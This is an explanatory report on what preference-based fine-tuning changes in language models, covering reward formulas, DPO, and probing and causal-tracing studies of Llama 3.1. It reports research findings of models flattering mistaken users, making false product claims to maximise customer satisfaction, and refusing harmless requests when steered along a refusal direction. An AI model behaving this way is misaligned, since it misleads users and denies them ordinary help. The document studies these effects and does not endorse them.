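# What preference-based fine-tuning can and cannot change in how language models reason and use knowledge

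## How preference training works and what decides its effect

Preference-based fine-tuning adjusts a language model that has already learned to predict text. People, or programs standing in for them, compare answers the model has written, and further training makes answers of the higher-rated kind more likely. The method became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022, and it remains one of several stages in making a chat assistant. How deep its effects go is still disputed. One view is that it only selects among things the model could already say, while another is that it can change what the model treats as true, how it reasons, and how it behaves in situations that no rater saw.

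Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares how two models respond to the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model trained only to predict text, continued with "George W. Bush, the governor of Florida in 2006 was Jeb Bush", then moved on to a senator, an executive order on faith-based organisations and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training the Llama model further, answered that George W. Bush was the president, gave the dates of his two terms, and stopped.

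Both models produced the right name, so the model had learned the fact before the further training began. Unlike the first model, the second treats the sentence as a question and answers it. This change cannot be attributed to preference comparisons alone, because Tülu 3 had also gone through other kinds of training.

### From predicting text to answering questions

Pretraining produces a base model by training a network on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) to predict the next one. All later training is called post-training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern for post-training with InstructGPT, an OpenAI model.

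To build InstructGPT, researchers hired 40 contractors and worked in three steps. First, the contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate such answers on about 13,000 prompts, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Next, the contractors ranked several of the model's own answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The researchers used these rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, in effect a prediction of how much the raters would like the answer. Finally, the language model answered 31,000 prompts without human labels, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model's weights to favor answers that scored well. Training the reward model and using it for reinforcement learning is called reinforcement learning from human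 feedback (RLHF). Raters preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, reports that much of the feedback now comes from other AI models, and that developers now devote more of their computing to verifiable rewards, where an automatic check such as a unit test supplies the score. This report uses "grader" for whatever does the scoring, whether a person, a reward model or a test.

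Preference training uses preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two answers, and a record of which answer the rater chose. As Lambert points out in the book's chapter on preference data, the chosen answer is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. This matters for knowledge because a rater who picks the less bad of two false answers still produces a usable training pair.

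### Turning comparisons into scores

Pairs give an order, whereas training needs a number. The usual bridge is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a rater preferring one answer to another depends on the difference between their scores:

$$\Pr[\,y_w \text{ beats } y_l\,] = \sigma(d), \qquad d = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

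Here $y_w$ is the winning answer and $y_l$ the losing one. When their scores are equal, each has an even chance of winning. The higher-scoring answer wins about 62% of the time when the difference is 0.5, and about 88% when it is 2. To fit a reward model, researchers minimise $-\log \sigma(d)$ averaged over all pairs, which penalises scoring a rejected answer above the chosen one.

Only differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt matter, so adding ten to every score would change nothing. Each score also has to combine accuracy, tone, length, kindness and anything else that influenced the rater. The lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* adds that preferences drift, depend on framing, and sometimes run in circles (A over B, B over C, C over A), which no single score can express.

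### The objective and its solution

Suppose a developer trained the model simply to get the highest score. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the ideal outcome would be a model that gives the one top-scoring answer every time and nothing else, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. In real experiments the symptom is text that grows repetitive and less fluent. Developers therefore charge a price for moving away from the starting model:

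$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The model being trained, $\pi$, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $\pi(y\mid x)$. The starting model, $\pi_0$, is the "base model" in the formulas, although in practice it has usually been through SFT already. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_0(y\mid x)$ over answers drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The whole second term is the KL penalty, and $\tau$ sets its weight. A small $\tau$ lets the reward change the model a lot.

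This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\tau}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_0(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\tau}$$

Each answer's new probability is its old probability multiplied by a factor that depends on its score, then divided by $Z$ so that the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives $r = \tau\log(\pi^*/\pi_0) + \tau\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective gives $\tau\log Z - \tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best possible $\pi$.

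Korbak and colleagues read the solution as an application of Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior, the exponentiated reward as the evidence, and the trained model as the posterior. On this reading, preference training reweights outputs the base model could already produce. Lambert has long defended a looser version of this idea, which he calls the elicitation theory of post-training. One of his examples is OLMoE, a small open model whose average on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 when its developers redid the post-training and left most of the pretraining unchanged. He now thinks elicitation is probably the right picture only for light post-training recipes and fits the heavy reinforcement learning of recent frontier models less well. Reweighting is also a weaker limit than it sounds, because a long and entirely correct derivation may have a minute probability under the base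 model, and a strong enough tilt would still make it routine.

There is also a way to reach the same target without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the rearranged equation for $r$ above and substitute it into the Bradley–Terry formula. Since only the difference between two scores on the same prompt matters, the troublesome term $\tau \log Z$ cancels, and what remains is a loss that depends on the language model alone:

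$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\tau\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)} \;-\; \tau\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, compared with their probabilities in the starting model. Its training objective averages over the preference pairs. DPO is far simpler and cheaper to run than RLHF, and Lambert estimates that it gets about 80% or more of the final performance.

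### When a behaviour becomes more common

People usually care less about a single answer than about whether a kind of answer, such as one that endorses a false claim, will become more or less frequent. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive an exact expression for this change in their ICML paper *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They write $\beta$ for $1/\tau$, so a large $\beta$ in their formulas means strong training, whereas Rafailov and colleagues and Korbak and colleagues write $\beta$ for $\tau$ itself. Everything here is in terms of $\tau$.

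Fix a prompt. Let $g(y)$ be 1 if an answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not, and write $w(y) = e^{r(y)/\tau}$ for the exponentiated reward. Let $\mathbb{E}_0$ stand for an average over the base model's own answers and $\mathbb{E}_*$ for an average over the trained model's. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by $w/Z$, so the new frequency of the behaviour is $\mathbb{E}_0[g\,w]/Z$. The old frequency is $\mathbb{E}_0[g]$, which is the same as $\mathbb{E}_0[g]\,\mathbb{E}_0[w]/Z$, because $Z$ is just $\mathbb{E}_0[w]$. Subtracting one from the other gives

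$$\mathbb{E}_*[g] - \mathbb{E}_0[g] \;=\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_0[g\,w] - \mathbb{E}_0[g]\,\mathbb{E}_0[w]}{Z} \;=\; \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_0(g, w)}{Z}$$

Since $Z$ is positive, the change in a behaviour's frequency has the same sign as the covariance. A behaviour becomes more common exactly when it correlates positively with exponentiated reward among the base model's own answers.

For a behaviour that is either present or absent, odds give the clearest picture. If $p$ is the old frequency and $p'$ the new one, then

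$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} \;=\; \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $w$ among answers with the behaviour and $m_0$ the average among the rest.

This example uses made-up numbers and a prompt from Shapira and colleagues. A user asks whether muscle can turn into fat if you don't exercise, and adds a hesitant, incorrect guess that it can. If the base model endorses the guess in 30% of its answers, every endorsing answer scores 0.5 higher than every correcting one, and $\tau = 0.5$, then $m_1/m_0 = e^{0.5/0.5} = e \approx 2.72$. The odds of endorsement rise from $0.3/0.7 \approx 0.43$ to about 1.16, which is a rate of about 54%. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a score difference of 0.5 means that raters prefer the endorsing answer 62% of the time, so a fairly mild preference among raters is enough to turn a minority answer into the majority one.

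The outcome is very different for other starting points, as these results of the same calculation show:

| Rate in the base model | Reward gap 0 | Reward gap 0.5, τ = 0.5 | Reward gap 0.5, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 54% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.27% | 13% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A behaviour that starts at 0.1% also has its odds multiplied by $e$, but that raises it to only 0.27%, which is still too rare for a casual user to notice. If the base model never shows a behaviour, or shows it in every answer, its rate stays the same whatever the grader rewards, because the answers that would have to become more likely start with zero probability. The rate also stays the same if the reward gap is zero.

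The reward gap in the table is the average score of answers with the behaviour minus the average score of those without it. It predicts the outcome so well there only because all the answers within each group have the same score. When scores vary, the averages can mislead, as a construction by Shapira and colleagues shows. For example, suppose answers with the behaviour always score 1, while nine in ten of the others score 0 and one in ten scores 3, for an average of 0.3. The reward gap favours the behaviour, and weak training ($\tau = 10$) raises its rate from 30% to 31%. Strong training ($\tau = 0.5$) from the same starting point lowers the rate to 7%, because the rare answers that score 3 dominate the exponential. The reward gap therefore reliably predicts the direction of change when training is weak, but predicting it under strong training requires looking at the best-scoring answers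 of each kind.

### Three questions for any behaviour

The effect of preference training on a behaviour depends on whether the model already produces it sometimes, whether the grader can tell it apart from other behaviour, and whether the change carries over to new situations. The covariance identity covers only the first two, because it treats each prompt as a separate problem with its own answers and solution.

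Real language models give every string of text some probability above zero, so what matters in practice is whether a behaviour turns up among the answers that somebody scores. A behaviour that occurs in 0.1% of answers appears once on average in a batch of a thousand, and more than a third of such batches contain no example of it. Some correct answers are rarer still. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) sampled 1,000 answers from three open models to each of about 1,700 factual questions. For 9% of the questions, the right answer never came up, even though a classifier reading the model's internal states ranked it above every wrong answer. A grader that scores only the sampled answers would have no correct one to reward on these questions.

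Repeated rounds of preference training can still make a rare behaviour common. Ouyang and colleagues note that their second and third steps can repeat indefinitely, with fresh comparisons on the latest model, and Lambert counts 14 stages in the data collection for Meta's Llama 2. Suppose each round starts from the previous round's model and the reward gap in the example stays the same. Each round then multiplies the odds of the behaviour by $e$, so a behaviour that began at 0.1% passes 50% in the seventh round. (The rounds do not compound in this way if the penalty keeps tying the model to the original starting point.) Supervised fine-tuning is quicker. A few thousand demonstrations can lift a behaviour from practically never to often, and preference training can then strengthen it further. Preference pairs from a different model can have a similar effect, since the chosen answer may be one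 that the model in training would hardly ever have written. The claim that "preference training taught the model to do X" is therefore hard to assess without knowing what training came before it.

The reward gap can be zero because raters do not care about the behaviour or because they cannot detect it. A rater who does not know whether muscle turns into fat will choose between two answers on other grounds, so accuracy is not rewarded on that prompt. Noise in the ratings also shrinks the gap, and there is a good deal of it. Korbak and colleagues cite 72% agreement among the InstructGPT raters. Worse, the gap can have the wrong sign, for instance when raters prefer answers that confirm the user's opinion.

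Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models score agreement with a mistaken user above correction, and tested whether this predicts what happens when answers are selected by reward. For each of several thousand prompts in which a user states or hints at a mistaken view, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that gave the correct information, then scored all 128 with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. The researchers then split the prompts by which kind of answer scored higher and had a different model answer them using "best-of-N", which draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. As N grew, agreement with the mistaken user became more common on prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

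This is decent evidence for the direction of the effect but weaker evidence for its size. The measured gaps may partly reflect differences in style, because the agreeing and correcting answers came from different instructions and the researchers did not control for length or warmth. Best-of-N also changes no weights and only picks among finished answers, one prompt at a time. It therefore comes close to the idealised setting of the formula but provides no evidence about carry-over.

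Real training departs from the formula because of carry-over. A network uses the same weights for all prompts and answers, so an adjustment that makes one answer more likely also changes the likelihood of others. Sometimes developers hope for this. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT could follow instructions about computer code, and sometimes instructions in other languages, though such prompts were very rare in its training data. But the same training had the unintended effect of making the model worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. The researchers reduced this damage by mixing pretraining updates into the process.

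Preference training can make the preferred answer less likely and an answer with the opposite meaning more likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train small models on a single prompt about whether the model agreed with a statement, with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and "Yes" was among the words that gained. This can happen because the DPO loss falls whenever the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the other, even if both become less likely and other words gain the lost probability. The network represents "No" and "Never" similarly, so the update acts mainly along the direction in which they differ and raises the probability of words that lie in that direction, whatever their meaning.

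Something similar happened with whole answers when Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer some refusals of unsafe requests to other responses. The model's refusal rate on a standard set of such requests dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. Filtering out the pairs whose two answers had the most similar internal representations largely prevented this. So the preferences did not make the drop inevitable. It came from how training on them updated the shared weights, and it could not have been predicted from the covariance identity.

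### Knowledge, assertion and tone

Saying that training changed what a model "knows" can mean at least four things: it changed what the model has stored, what it internally represents as true, what it asserts, or how confident it sounds. For example, a model may have stored the claim that muscle turns into fat, along with the information that many people believe it and that doctors deny it. The model may represent the claim as false but still tell a hopeful user that it is true, either flatly or with hedges. Rafailov and colleagues make a related point when they explain why preference training exists. We want a model to be aware of a misconception that half of all people hold, but not to assert it in half of its answers about it.

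Gekhman and colleagues measure the gap between the knowledge a model stores and the knowledge it expresses. They define knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, in which a scoring method ranks the correct answer higher. An external method may use only the probabilities the model assigns to words, while an internal method may also use its hidden states. Their internal method was a simple classifier trained on other questions. It found more knowledge than the external methods in all three models, by 40% on average, though the gap ranged from 14% for a Llama model to 57% for a Gemma model. All three models had already been through post-training and the study has no before-and-after comparison, so it doesn't show whether preference training widened the gap. It does show that we can't infer from a wrong answer, as is often done, that the model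 lacks the fact.

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) distinguishes accuracy, meaning that a model's beliefs match the facts, from honesty, meaning that its statements match its beliefs. The two need separate measurements, but according to the paper, developers often mistake tests of accuracy for tests of honesty.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measured both sides of that line before and after RLHF. Their models acted as shopping assistants in a simulated marketplace, and the reward was the customer's immediate satisfaction. The researchers controlled what the assistant could see about the feature the customer wanted. When the product data didn't specify whether the product had the feature, Llama-3-8b claimed that it did in 20.9% of cases before training and 84.5% afterwards. When the data showed that the feature was missing, the false claim rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The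 odds of making the claim rose by factors of about 21 and 16 respectively, so by the formula, training pushed the model towards the claim almost as strongly when the data contradicted it as when the data left it open.

To estimate belief, Liang and colleagues asked the model the same questions in multiple-choice form and recorded the probability of each option. Training changed these estimates much less than it changed the model's claims. They conclude that the model lost more of its commitment to reporting the truth than of its knowledge of it. They also propose an index of how disconnected claims are from beliefs, $1 - |r_{pb}|$, where $r_{pb}$ is the correlation between the probability a model gives a statement and whether it asserts it. The index is near 0 when claims follow beliefs and near 1 when they are unrelated. (A model that systematically said the opposite of what it believed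 would also score near 0, because its claims would still depend on its beliefs.) A multiple-choice probability is still a model output under a different prompt, and "belief" here should be taken to mean no more than that. The experiment does show that two ways of asking can give different results after training, and that a study which looked only at the sales talk would have reported a loss of knowledge.

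Tone is a separate matter, since "Studies suggest it may help in some cases" and "it helps" can rest on the same evidence. Liang and colleagues accordingly count vague qualifiers and unsupported confident claims as different faults. Raters see an answer's wording but not the probabilities behind it. If they prefer assured phrasing, the reward gap favours it whether or not the content is right, and the model will sound more assured without any change in the facts it states. Strong training also directly distorts one natural measure of a model's confidence, which is how often it gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. In the table above, with $\tau = 0.1$, the false claim about muscle goes from 30% of answers to 98%. The model would then look almost certain of the claim, although it had only been rewarded for agreeing and had received no new evidence about muscle or fat.

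## What training changed and left alone inside Llama 3.1

Liang and colleagues compared two outputs of the same model, its sales talk and its answers to a multiple-choice test. Comparing a model's internal computations before and after training shows more directly whether its knowledge changed. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* for two small open models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B. They compared each base model with its developer's finished chat version, called Instruct, and with a version that had gone through supervised fine-tuning only.

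The SFT model comes from the Allen Institute's Tülu 3 project, whereas Meta trained Instruct separately with its own data and recipe. A difference between SFT and Instruct could therefore come from preference training or from the developers' different choices, and a difference between base and Instruct reflects everything Meta did after pretraining.

### Tracing a fact through the network

Each of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers computes a hidden state, a list of 4,096 numbers, for every token in the prompt. A token's hidden state can depend only on that token and the ones before it. Causal tracing identifies which hidden states affect an answer by copying them from one run of the model into another.

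Take the false statement "The city of Seattle is in France" and its true partner, "The city of Paris is in France". Du and colleagues placed each statement after four labelled examples, two true and two false, and followed it with "This statement is:", so that the model would complete the text with TRUE or FALSE. They then ran the model in three ways:

1. The model reads the true statement about Paris, and the researchers save every hidden state.
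2. The model reads the false statement about Seattle, and they save those states too.
3. The model reads the Seattle statement again, but this time the researchers overwrite one hidden state, at one layer and one token, with the corresponding state from the Paris run.

After the third run, Du and colleagues record $\log[P(\text{TRUE})/P(\text{FALSE})]$. If the swap changes the answer from FALSE to TRUE, the copied state carried information that determines the answer. They repeat the third run for every layer and token to map where that information is, then average the maps over many pairs (238 for the Llama statements about cities), using only pairs whose words split into tokens in the same way.

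The three positions that mattered were the city, the country and the last token of the prompt. The country mattered even though both statements name France, because the hidden state for "France" already contains information about the city before it.

The maps for base and Instruct were almost the same, with correlations from 0.981 to 0.998 across seven sets of statements, including number comparisons, Spanish translations and negated sentences. For base and SFT the range was 0.979 to 0.998. The maps matched even on the set containing facts from the Tülu fine-tuning data. The Mistral models gave correlations above 0.96, except between base and SFT on negated translations, such as "The Spanish word 'piel' does not mean 'skin'", where the correlation was −0.08. The SFT model gave TRUE an average probability of about 78% on the false statements in this set, so there were hardly any FALSE answers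 for the swaps to change.

The correlations slightly overstate how closely the maps match. Before comparing the maps, Du and colleagues set every value in the lower half of the range to zero and rounded the rest to ten steps. Most positions have little influence, so much of the agreement consists of shared zeros. At some positions, the maps differed by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. "Storage location" is also a loose term, because the method shows where information appears while the model processes a sentence, not which weights hold the fact. If training had made the model link a handful of cities to the wrong countries, the average over 238 pairs would barely have changed.

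Du and colleagues also copied the state from one model into another. Inserting the base model's state into a post-trained model almost always worked, but the reverse often failed. They conclude that post-trained models can still use the base model's representations of facts but have also developed new ones, which the base model cannot use. They suggest that a correction to an outdated fact, worked out on the base model, should therefore carry over to the chat model. The failures in the reverse direction don't show that the post-trained model had learned new facts, because an old fact encoded in a new way would also fail to transfer.

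### A direction for truth

Du and colleagues next looked for a difference between true and false statements that holds across subjects. They averaged the hidden states of true statements and subtracted the average for false ones:

$$t = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{true}}|}\sum_{s\in D_{\text{true}}} h(s) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{false}}|}\sum_{s\in D_{\text{false}}} h(s)$$

Here $h(s)$ is the hidden state at the last token of statement $s$, taken from the 12th layer in the Llama models. The truthfulness direction $t$ points from the centre of the false statements to the centre of the true ones. To classify a new statement, the researchers compute $\sigma(h(s)\cdot t)$, which is high when the hidden state lies far along that direction. A simple classifier like this, applied to hidden states, is called a probe.

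A probe might find a pattern in any large network. To test this, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports results for a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. Probes did little better than guessing, scoring between 0.50 and 0.58 on AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. With the pretrained weights, they scored 1.0. The distinction between true and false statements therefore comes from pretraining rather than the probe.

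If post-training had moved the direction, a probe built on the base model should do badly on Instruct. Du and colleagues tested this on six sets of statements, each time building the probe from the other five sets. The table gives the percentage of statements classified correctly:

| Statements about | Base probe on base | Instruct probe on Instruct | Base probe on Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.1 | 94.7 | 95.9 |
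| Spanish translations | 97.2 | 95.2 | 98.9 |
| Inventors | 92.7 | 88.7 | 92.2 |
| Animal classes | 97.2 | 98.8 | 96.5 |
| Element symbols | 92.0 | 96.2 | 95.1 |
| Scientific facts | 77.1 | 82.5 | 80.9 |

Applied to Instruct, the base model's probe did better than Instruct's own on three sets and worse on the other three, with gaps of at most four percentage points. On the cities set, it classified far more statements correctly in Instruct than in the base model. So post-training may have separated true statements from false ones more cleanly on that set while leaving the direction much the same.

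A probe can detect information that the model never uses, so Du and colleagues also tested whether adding the direction to the hidden states changed the model's answers. Instruct normally labels "The city of Paris is in China" FALSE with near certainty. After the addition, it answered TRUE with 94% probability, whether the direction came from Instruct or from the base model. Across the six sets, the two directions' effects on Instruct differed by no more than 0.04, on a scale where 1 is a complete reversal.

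These findings concern short, unambiguous statements. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) finds that the truth direction varies with the instructions in the prompt, and that probes don't transfer to harder tasks because the hidden states of true and false statements remain entangled in those tasks.

Post-training appears to change how a model represents truth when a user's opinion is involved. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) asked models multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics, then repeated them with a short biography of a user who claimed expertise and named an answer. When a model dropped its own answer for the user's, they tested whether probes trained on ordinary true and false statements would classify the new answer as false. The probes' AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of Llama's 8B and 70B models,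 but 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions.

Ying and colleagues suggest that this separation could help explain why chat models flatter users more than base models do. But their evidence is a correlation, and 0.74 was already a weak score. The result still limits what we can conclude from the stable direction in Llama 3.1. Statements like "The city of Paris is in France" don't involve a user with an opinion, so a study that used only such statements would miss this change.

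### Refusal and confidence

Du and colleagues calculated a refusal direction in the same way, as the difference between the average hidden states for harmful and harmless requests. In Llama, however, the base model's refusal direction had very low similarity to those of the SFT and Instruct models.

The base model's refusal direction also transferred poorly. When the researchers added Instruct's own refusal direction to its hidden states, Instruct refused all of 100 harmless requests. It refused 98% of them with the SFT model's direction, but only 8% with the base model's. Google's Gemma-2-9B showed the same contrast, refusing 75% with its own direction and 9% with its base model's. A small Qwen model from Alibaba refused 68% and 27%, respectively. The one exception was the Llama SFT model, which refused 85% of harmless requests with the base direction. Du and colleagues suspect that this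 model was unusually prone to refusing.

The Llama base model already refused 21% of harmful requests, while Instruct refused 98%, so training multiplied the odds of refusal by about 180. Such a large change is possible under the reweighting formula because the base model already refused some requests. But the formula describes only outputs. A model can produce the reweighted frequencies through internal mechanisms that the base model did not have, and the poor transfer suggests that this happened with refusal.

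Chat models also tend to be more confident than their base models, and are often less well calibrated. Du and colleagues looked for the cause in "entropy neurons", units in the last layers that make a model more or less certain without changing which word it ranks first. Of the ten clearest examples in each model, Llama's base and Instruct models shared eight, and its base and SFT models shared all ten. The weights of the shared neurons had also hardly changed, so they concluded that these neurons do not explain the difference in confidence. They compared the neurons' weights but not how strongly the neurons fire, so the same neurons might still act differently in the trained model.

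### Separating the stages

Some developers release a copy of the model after every stage of post-training, so researchers can see when a change occurred. In the Tülu project's copies of Llama-3.1-8B, *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) finds distinct changes in the overall shape of the representations during SFT, DPO and training on verifiable rewards. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) finds that OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute, has a working refusal direction after SFT, which stays closely aligned with the final one through the later stages.

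*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) is the most detailed comparison of this kind. Laubrock studied six open base models and their post-trained versions to find out whether post-training changes what a model represents or how it turns the representation into an answer. One test used true and false statements with negations. Probes could separate the true statements from the false almost perfectly in every model, including the base models. Several base models nevertheless gave answers that did not reflect this distinction, and post-training corrected those answers.

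In another test, the models judged whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Probes again separated the two well, but the models' answers did so poorly, and post-training mostly made them worse. Laubrock measured this with $d'$, which he calculated from the probabilities behind the answers because many models gave nearly every text the same verdict. A $d'$ of zero means the probabilities do not separate human from AI texts, and a negative value means the models leaned more towards "AI" for human texts than for AI texts. Post-training lowered $d'$ by 0.34 on average.

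He swapped hidden states between the base and SFT versions of two models to find where the change lay, a method similar to causal tracing. On textbook summaries, the Swiss model Apertus scored 0.43 before SFT and −0.04 afterwards. When the SFT model received the base model's hidden states for the summary halfway through the network, it scored −0.11. Giving it the base model's states for the question that followed the summary restored the score to 0.41. By that depth, the damage was therefore in how the model used the text when processing the question. In the lower layers of Apertus, part of the change was in the hidden states for the text.

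Most of these changes occurred during SFT. On the summaries, an OLMo 2 model fell from −0.12 to −0.50 after SFT, then rose to −0.46 after preference training and −0.44 after the last stage of reinforcement learning. In one OLMo 3 model, however, the decline on short chat messages came only with DPO. Raters seldom choose between answers based on whether they correctly identify AI-written text, so the reward gap for this skill was probably close to zero. These results therefore don't show that preference training is weak in general.

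Laubrock also found that post-training changed how strongly the models responded to being told what share of the texts were by an AI. He gave the share as either 20% or 80%. Going from 20% to 80% changes the odds from 1:4 to 4:1, so an ideal judge's odds of answering "AI" would rise 16-fold, a shift of $\ln 16 \approx 2.77$ in log-odds. The base models shifted by only 0.18 to 1.40, while five of the six post-trained models shifted too far, by 3.67 to 10.93. Their log-odds also varied more from text to text than the base models' did, so at least part of the overshoot reflects a general tendency to give more extreme probabilities.

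### When preference training was the only training

In an older experiment that isolated the preference stage, Lee, Bai and colleagues (*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, 2024) used DPO to make GPT-2 medium (about 355 million parameters) produce less toxic text. Each preference pair contained an ordinary continuation of a Wikipedia sentence, which the training favoured, and a toxic one. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score dropped from 0.453 to 0.208.

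Lee and colleagues had already found neurons in the base model that promoted abusive words. Each one fires when the hidden state matches a certain pattern, and then adds a fixed vector to the hidden state. DPO left these vectors practically unchanged. Every set of weights they compared had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, where 1 means that the direction is identical. But the neurons fired less, because tiny changes spread over the earlier layers had shifted the hidden state away from the patterns that activate them. The model had learned to bypass these neurons, not lost them. Lee and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty is why the changes were so small and widely spread.

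*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), which Lee co-authored, disputes part of this explanation. It repeated the analysis on GPT-2 medium and three newer models, including Llama-3.1-8B. Setting the toxic neurons in each original model to their post-DPO activity levels, with everything else unchanged, reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of the reduction in toxicity. The rest came from slight shifts across all the neurons of this type. Roughly half of these neurons moved the model away from toxicity and the others moved it towards toxicity, with a net reduction. Quietening a few neurons was therefore a minor part of the mechanism, especially in the newer models. The broader conclusion still held, because the weights had again barely moved and much of the capacity for abuse remained.

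In *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied other preferences, such as favouring a supplied document over the model's memory when the two conflict. They switched off components of a model one at a time to see whether each promoted or opposed the preferred behaviour. DPO substantially reorganised these effects and could weaken the opposing ones, but some of those persisted.

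### The superficial alignment hypothesis

These findings bear on the well-known superficial alignment hypothesis. *LIMA* (2023) proposed that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment then teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If so, a small number of examples should be enough, so *LIMA* used just 1,000 prompts, with answers in the style of a helpful assistant, for supervised fine-tuning. The hypothesis resembles Lambert's elicitation theory but puts more weight on style and format.

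The stable maps and truthfulness directions in Llama 3.1 fit the hypothesis well. Refusal fits less well, unless it counts as a format. "Knowledge", "capabilities" and "format" have no agreed definitions, so critics and defenders of the hypothesis can interpret the same result differently.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, offer a definition that avoids these words. They ask how long a computer program must be to reach a given score $\delta$ on a task $T$ when it can use a model's weights $\theta$:

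$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P\{\,\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\,\}$$

The program $P$ may contain training examples, a small update to the weights or a prompt, all of which count towards its length. The hypothesis is that many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one when a pretrained model is available.

Their experiments provide the strongest recent support for it. Programs of about 151 kilobytes could adapt models of 3 to 32 billion parameters to perform strongly on some of the tasks, which covered school mathematics, translation and following instructions. Zhang and colleagues found a comparable result for preferences. They froze all of their models' weights and trained between 256 and 16,384 additional numbers that adjusted the hidden states at a few points. The results were competitive with DPO on three tasks.

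But Vergara-Browne and colleagues also show how much post-training adds. They typically needed programs of megabytes to gigabytes to get the best performance from a model that had only been pretrained. A post-trained model reached the same level with programs several orders of magnitude shorter. The weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up about 14 gigabytes at the usual precision, so adding gigabytes is hardly superficial. The measure also leaves out the work of finding the program, and even a short one may take a great deal of data and computing to find.

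The main criticism is that style and ability improve at different rates. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) reports that gains in style and format level off after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts. Performance on tasks such as mathematics keeps rising with more examples, following a power law, mainly because the model reasons better. The study also finds that training a model to reason can help it take in knowledge from after its pretraining ended. Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts has drawbacks, which the next section covers. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) reports a similar difference in a one-billion-parameter model, where a little SFT taught the form of an answer and reinforcement learning then improved the reasoning.

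Both criticisms, however, rest on gains in ability that came from worked examples or from rewards for verified answers, not from preference training. Such examples and rewards give a model more information about what is correct than a rater's choice between two answers does. The hypothesis may therefore be closer to the truth for preference training than for post-training as a whole.

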